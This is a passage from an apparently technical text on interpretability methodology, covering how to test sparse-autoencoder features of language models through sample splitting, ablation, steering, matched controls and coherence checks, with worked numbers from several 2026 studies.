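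Some features become active only once the model is writing, such as one that detects a mistake in a calculation. For these, the researcher can choose a point in the answer and measure the feature's activity up to that point and the behaviour after it. The researcher has to leave out answers in which the behaviour has already occurred by that point, because a model that has hedged once will probably hedge again, and the feature may be responding to the first instance.

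### Extreme activations on a second reading

Choosing contexts for their extreme activations causes another distortion, regression to the mean. An activation depends partly on the concept and partly on incidental details of the wording. The contexts with the highest activations tend to be those where the details happened to push it up, so a paraphrase that keeps the concept will usually activate the feature less. If the two readings have the same mean $\mu$ and spread, a correlation of $r$ and a roughly linear relationship, the expected second reading is

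$$E[a_2 \mid a_1] = \mu + r\,(a_1 - \mu)$$

With a mean of 2 and a correlation of 0.6, contexts that averaged 10 on the first reading will average 6.8 on the second.

This can make an edit look effective when it is not. Suppose a researcher removes the concept from those contexts and the average activation drops from 10 to 6.5. A neutral paraphrase would have lowered it to 6.8, so removing the concept accounts for only 0.3 of the 3.5-point drop. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the same problem in studies where researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment. Afterwards, the quiet neurons seem to have become more active and the active ones quieter, even if the data are pure noise. Researchers can control for this by also paraphrasing the active contexts without removing the concept.

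A second dictionary can also serve as a second reading, and the top token will often change, as Noël found.

Behaviour also regresses to the mean when the model samples its answers at random. If a model refuses each of 200 borderline prompts half of the time, one run will divide them into about 100 refused and 100 answered prompts, but in a second run the model would refuse about half of each group. Any feature that separates the two groups does so by chance. Collecting several answers per prompt and using the refusal rate reduces this problem.

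### Separate contexts for selection and testing

Sample splitting protects against chance differences by using one set of contexts to choose the feature and another to measure its effect. This makes the measurement less precise. Splitting the 200 prompts of the refusal example in half leaves 50 per group for the test, which raises the standard error of $d$ from 0.14 to 0.20. The test half also must not be used for further selection. A researcher who tests ten unrelated features on it and reports only the largest $d$ should still expect a value of about 0.31 by chance.

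Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. In another comparison, they selected up to ten features per task and ablated them together on prompts not used in the selection. Features chosen with gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. They call this comparison post hoc because they planned it after seeing their overall results. They call their steering comparisons descriptive because they used the evaluation prompts to set the size of the steering steps. These labels show readers where the test data may have influenced the analysis.

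Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, used 18 contexts to choose 71 features of a small open model, then tested them on 18 separate groups of contexts. Only 57 of the features were active in the new contexts, so the other 14 could not be tested. Testing on the original 18 contexts would not have revealed this. The 57 features gave 303 ablations. A formula based on the model's sensitivity to small changes ranked their effects almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.997, compared with 0.896 for activation strength). Because the ablations came from only 18 groups, Picozzi resampled the groups and obtained an interval of 0.069 to 0.136 for the difference between the two correlations. Because the features were tested on separate contexts, this is good evidence for the formula, but only for one autoencoder.

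*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also keeps the autoencoder's training data separate, dividing 1,200 sequences into 60 percent for training, 20 percent for choosing features and 20 percent for testing them. The top tokens of the twelve features that first seemed most selective occurred only 3 to 29 times in new text, too few for an intervention. A search for the most selective features tends to favour rare ones, because a feature that fires only a few times can easily look perfectly selective.

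A random split puts the same kind of text in both halves, so it can't show whether a finding holds for other kinds of text. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies how features respond when a prompt changes. To test whether its findings hold more widely, it also selects features with one type of change left out, then tests them on that type. In 76 of 81 comparisons, the selected features distinguished changes of context from small local edits better than an equal number of random features from the same candidate pool.

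Choosing and testing features on the same kind of prompt affects some claims more than others. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, picked features that were more active on prompts from a safety benchmark than on neutral text, then steered with them on prompts from the same benchmark. In one setting, 88 of 100 features could raise the refusal rate by ten points, but that share may well be lower on other prompts. Their main finding is that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary need less steering, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55. They calculated closeness from the dictionary alone, so chance patterns in the prompts are unlikely to explain this correlation.

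An intervention can also provide new data. A small exploratory study tested whether Gemma 3 4B detects when someone injects a concept's direction into its internal activity. The study ranked 262,144 features by how much more active they were when the model reported an injection than when it missed one. This produced 11 candidates, with labels about self-monitoring, emotion and hedging. Ablating all 11 did not lower the detection rate, which was 75 percent with ablation and 70 percent without. Activating them without an injection did not raise the rate of false reports, which was 35 percent, compared with 49 percent normally.

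The study's explanation is that the features respond to the answer the model is forming, like the hedging feature that fires on "may". With 80 trials per test, the tests could have missed a small causal role. The normal rate of false reports also suggests a problem with the ranking. If the model reports an injection in half of the trials without one, many of its correct reports must be lucky guesses, and the 11 features may reflect only its tendency to say yes.

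## Ablation and steering in active and inactive contexts

Ablation and steering avoid the main weakness of comparing active with inactive contexts, because the text is the same with and without the edit. Apart from random sampling of the answers, only the change to the feature can explain a difference in behaviour. The researcher still has to choose the texts, and the result depends on whether the feature was active in them.

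### What each edit does in each context

The common edits change the activation by different amounts, depending on where it started:

| Edit | Activation was 10 | Activation was 2 | Activation was 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −10 | −2 | 0 |
| Adding 5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Setting to 5 | −5 | +3 | +5 |

Since ablating a silent feature changes nothing, every inactive context adds a zero to the average. If the feature is active in a share $q$ of the test contexts, then

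$$\text{average effect over all contexts} = q \times \text{average effect over active contexts}$$

Suppose ablating a side-effects feature lowers hedging by 20 points where the feature is active, and it is active in 5 percent of the test contexts. The average drop over all contexts is 1 point. This correctly estimates how much the model's hedging across the corpus depends on the feature, but a reader could easily conclude that the feature hardly matters.

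In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) define ablation effects only for contexts where the feature is active. Because of this restriction, they set aside features with fewer than eight usable contexts, which removed 45 percent of the 19,382 features they had selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in.

Setting a feature to a fixed value can completely hide its effect in the average across contexts. Suppose hedging rises by one point per unit of activation, and the activation is 10 in half of the contexts and 0 in the other half. Setting it to 5 lowers hedging by 5 points in the first half and raises it by 5 in the second, so the average change is zero. Fixing the activation far above its natural maximum, as Templeton and colleagues sometimes did, raises it in every context, but to a level that never occurs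 without intervention.

Adding the same amount of a feature in every context avoids the change of sign, but where the feature was inactive, it may put the model in a state that was rare during training. Suppose a researcher adds the side-effects feature while the model processes a soup recipe. Even at the feature's usual strength, the features for drugs, doses and patients that normally accompany it are off, so adding it may have a different effect than it has in medical text.

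Ablating a feature in active contexts tests whether the behaviour depends on it there, while adding the feature in inactive contexts tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A feature can easily pass one test and fail the other, so averaging the two results makes little sense.

### How consistent the effects are

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four models. Duan tested each feature on the 16 contexts where it activated most strongly, 16 random ones, and 16 where it fired weakly or not at all. Each context was a 48-token passage from Wikipedia. Duan added the feature's direction once, at the last token, and recorded the change in the logits, the scores for every possible next token before the model converts them to probabilities.

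Stability is the average agreement between the change in each context and the mean change:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{c} \cos\left(\Delta\ell_c,\; \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)$$

Here $\Delta\ell_c$ is the change in the logits in context $c$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is its mean over all $n$ contexts. A second version takes the absolute value of each cosine, so a feature that pushes the logits in exactly opposite directions in different contexts still counts as stable.

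The study mainly tested whether measurements made before steering can predict stability and side effects. The predictors included how close the feature's direction is to its neighbours in the dictionary, which features fire together with it, and which tokens its direction promotes. On features not used for fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability was 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia-70M, 0.40 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B. With firing rate as the only predictor, the correlation was at most 0.12.

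Duan then used the predictions to pick 25 to 32 features per model that should steer cleanly and an equal number that should not, and steered with both groups on new contexts. The side-effect score is the number of later-layer features whose activation changed by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits. Stability is measured here without regard to sign.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Side effects, predicted clean | Side effects, predicted messy |
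|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The difference in stability was statistically significant only in GPT-2 and Pythia. The difference in side effects was significant in the other two models and, with weaker evidence, in GPT-2. The predictions are therefore useful, but whether they help avoid instability, side effects or both depends on the model.

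The levels of stability matter more than the differences between groups when choosing contexts. A stability of about 0.2 means that the change in one context has little in common with the average change. Unrelated changes would score about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.14 for 48 contexts, because each context's change is included in the average it is compared with.

Some of the gap between models may come from the size of the added vector. Adding a direction of length 1 makes only a small change to a vector whose length is in the hundreds, as in a chat version of Gemma 2 2B. If the model ran at low numerical precision, rounding errors could then account for a noticeable part of the measured change.

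Mixing active and inactive contexts could also lower stability. Duan mentions some measurements on the top-activating contexts alone but does not compare the three types, so the published results don't show whether mixing has this effect.

Hoang and colleagues' results suggest that the mixture is not the whole explanation. They used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, ablated each feature only where it was active, and still found that a feature's effects rarely shared one direction. Of the 10,632 city-country features with enough contexts, only 25 changed the logits in a consistent direction. For another 14 to 36 percent, depending on the dictionary, the effects varied within a small number of directions. They used the autoencoder's reconstructed vector in both runs and removed the feature in only one, so that poor reconstruction would not distort the comparison.

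They also studied features that are active when the model copies or looks up something in its prompt. Only 3 of 239 had effects in one consistent direction. This is expected, because a feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

For such a feature, the probability of one fixed word is a bad behaviour to measure. Ablation might lower the probability of "apple" in one context and leave it unchanged in 50 others, but it would consistently affect the probability of the correct word in each context.

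### When the label does not describe the effect

Researchers usually check a label by steering at only one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tried several strengths and found that a label can fail at some of them. The texts that most activated one feature of Qwen3 1.7B, a small chat model, contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but", so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the feature's direction at every token while the model answered eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 12 answers per question at each strength. For scale, the model's own vector had an average length of about 1,577.

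| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection" instead of giving disclaimers. Adding more of the feature should not have this effect if it simply produces disclaimers. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, which means that much of the text is damaged.

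A similar feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. With steering at −200, disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 percent of answers, and the share written in a collective "we" rose from 6 to 100 percent. The steered text was about as varied as unsteered text.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the range of activation found in the top contexts, not what the direction does in general. The Gemma case supports this for the direction but is weaker evidence about the feature. A feature's activation can't be negative, so subtracting the direction where the feature is inactive puts the model in a state the feature could never produce. It is also unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent case, but the steering strengths that changed the style had usually already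 damaged the text.

A label can also fail because a feature mainly responds to input and has little effect on output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the activation of the prompt's strongest feature. They then take the promoted token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

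$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it.

Researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the opposite pattern. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and almost no output score. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

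Features of the first kind may sort texts well and still have little effect under steering. Features of the second kind may be active in contexts that don't contain the labelled concept, because a feature can fire just before the model writes about hair, for example. The output score also comes from very strong steering on a single prompt where most features are inactive. It measures the effect of adding a feature to an inactive context, which may differ from what the feature contributes where it fires.

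Choosing features by output score improves steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report on AXBENCH, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, features with an output score of at least 0.1 reached 0.546, compared with the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But Arad and colleagues' setup scored 0.293 without any filter, so the filter accounts for a factor of about 1.9. At layer 31, the filter raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470.

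### Control features

Removing almost any active feature disturbs the model a little. To find out how much of an effect is specific to one feature, researchers compare it with the effects of removing other features that fire about as often and as strongly.

Hoang and colleagues did this with sets of features for tasks that the model solves from its prompt. In one task, the prompt links groups of trigger words to labels, and the model has to give the right label when a group reappears among unrelated words. Nine features of a TopK dictionary were active on at least 90 percent of these prompts. The researchers ablated all nine together, then repeated the test with 20 control sets of nine features matched on firing rate and activation size. Two other cases show how much the result varies:

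| Task and dictionary | Features removed | Accuracy after ablation | Average accuracy with control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Made-up rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Copying a sequence, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

Accuracy without ablation was 100 percent because the researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower accuracy, and the control sets show by how much. In the first row, removing nine comparable features would also lose about 6 of the 82 lost points. In the last row, the controls account for 1.7 of the 4.3 lost points. The researchers chose the features by how often they fired, so the drops do not come from selecting the features whose removal did the most damage.

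Control features need to be active in the test contexts, not just match the studied feature's firing rate on a general corpus. Suppose the studied feature and a control each fire on 2 percent of a corpus, and the researcher tests both on the studied feature's active set. The studied feature is active in every one of these contexts, but the control may be active in only a few. If so, ablating the control will seem harmless mostly because it was already inactive in most of them.

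Another option is to ablate each feature in the contexts where it is active. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for features that respond to one word and its variants. They measured how much ablation lowered the word's logit, and compared each feature with a random control from the same dictionary whose average activation was between half and twice the feature's own. Ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers across seven pairings of model and dictionary. However, the features and their controls are active in different texts, so differences between the texts can again affect the comparison.

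Another concern is that Cho and colleagues picked features whose directions resemble the model's vector for the word, so removing such a direction might lower that word's logit almost automatically. They therefore also used controls that resembled a word to a similar degree, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine layers tested.

Most of the effects are small. About half of the features are for ordinary nouns, and ablating these lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6 percent if the other logits stay the same. For numbers, the drop was 0.522.

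The result also depends on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues used the vector at the same layer to compute the word's rank after ablation. The rank stayed within about twice its value before ablation for 96 to 98 percent of the features in the Llama Scope dictionaries, compared with 62 to 71 percent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2. Other features in the Llama Scope dictionaries apparently carry much of the same information.

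Those two families of dictionaries belong to different models, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison used 627 words for which two dictionaries of the same Gemma model each had a feature. The BatchTopK features had significantly larger effects on later layers than the Gemma Scope ones. A small ablation effect can therefore mean that the dictionary's feature is easy to replace, even if the model relies heavily on the word.

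### Control directions

For steering, a common control is a random direction of the same length as the added one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the model's vector $h$. Adding an amount $c$ of it changes the vector's length by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{c^2}{\|h\|^2}}$$

and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1 divided by this factor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched both quantities. They subtracted three features with related labels (philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder) at the same time, while the model answered questions about itself or wrote ordinary instructions such as a soup recipe. The vector became about 1.5 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64 to the original, and 50 random directions at a suitable strength came close to the same values.

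The two edits damaged the text in different ways. With the three features removed, 7 of 72 answers kept the form of a recipe or instruction but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of content. This happened in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions. Subtracting the philosophy feature alone, at a strength that distorted the vector about as much, had this effect in 1 of 90 answers.

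A control experiment used five other sets of three features with similar geometry, all active on ordinary instructions, to check whether any three features would produce the same pattern. None of the 360 answers showed it, but the sets did cause other obvious faults in between 8 and 54 percent of the answers, such as a word repeated many times in a row.

Random directions are not harmless either. They reduced the variety of words to 0.65 of its normal level, exactly as much as the single philosophy feature did. A researcher who measured only the loss of variety would have concluded that this feature does nothing special. Matching the size of the edit makes a fair comparison possible, but the researcher still has to measure the particular behaviour that the feature is supposed to affect. (Dividing the effect by the size of the edit, as Noël does, is another way to deal with unequal edits.)

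### Checking that the text is still coherent

A strong edit can raise a behaviour score by ruining the text. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the three Qwen features instead of subtracting them, words such as "consciousness" and "existence" appeared in 32 of 36 answers to requests for recipes and other instructions. But the variety of words fell to about a third of its normal level, and every answer was repetitive or had too few different words. The usual automatic checks, which detect very short answers and immediate repetition of a word or character, flagged none of them.

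An automatic judge can make the same mistake. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), the strongest feature ablation left only 31 percent of answers coherent. A person read 30 incoherent answers that the judge had counted as successes and found that all 30 were degenerate text.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend dividing the number of different words in steered answers by the total number of words, then comparing the result with that for unsteered answers to the same prompts. They also look for repeated sequences of five words. Another common check is the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. This can mislead, because a genuine change of style gets a low probability, while a dull loop can get quite a high one. Reading a sample of the answers is still useful because each automatic check misses some kind of damage.

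The measured effect of steering also depends on how the researcher counts incoherent answers. Suppose 30 of 100 steered answers are coherent, and 15 of those show the behaviour. Dropping the other 70 gives a rate of 50 percent, but the prompts that still produce coherent answers under steering may be unusual. Keeping all 100 in the total, and counting an answer as a success only if it is coherent and shows the behaviour, gives 15 percent. This rate can be compared directly with the unsteered rate because both cover the same prompts.

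### From the causal effect to the observed difference

A causal effect of the feature need not explain the difference between the active and inactive sets. Let $Y_0$ be the behaviour after ablation. In inactive contexts $Y_0$ equals $Y$, since there is nothing to remove. The measured effect then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{E[Y - Y_0 \mid \text{active}]}_{\text{effect of the feature}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid \text{active}] - E[Y \mid \text{inactive}]}_{\text{difference that remains without it}}$$

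Suppose the model hedges in 62 percent of the active contexts and 42 percent of the inactive ones, and ablating the side-effects feature lowers the active rate to 57 percent. The feature then accounts for 5 points of the 20-point difference. The other 15 points remain after ablation, so something else in the texts or in the model must produce them.

That remainder has several possible sources. The active texts may still differ from the controls in tone or format. The concept may also affect hedging through other features, through the part of the vector that the autoencoder does not reconstruct, or through information the model has already copied to other tokens. Ablation does not distinguish between these sources, so a small effect is not evidence that side effects have little influence on hedging. Removing several related features together can reveal some of the influence that a single ablation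 misses, as long as the researcher also removes equally large sets of matched control features.

The feature's effect and the difference between the texts can also have opposite signs. If ablation lowered hedging in the active contexts from 62 to 30 percent, the feature's effect would be 32 points, more than the observed difference. Without the feature, the active texts would produce less hedging than the controls. If both sets had hedging rates of 42 percent, an equal and opposite difference between the texts could be canceling out an effect of the feature, so an observed difference of zero does not rule out a causal role.

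Steering in inactive contexts measures how the model would behave if the feature were active in texts where it normally is not, so it does not estimate either part of the equation. Even if adding the side-effects feature to soup recipes makes the model hedge, the feature may contribute little to hedging in medical texts, where other features may already have the same effect.
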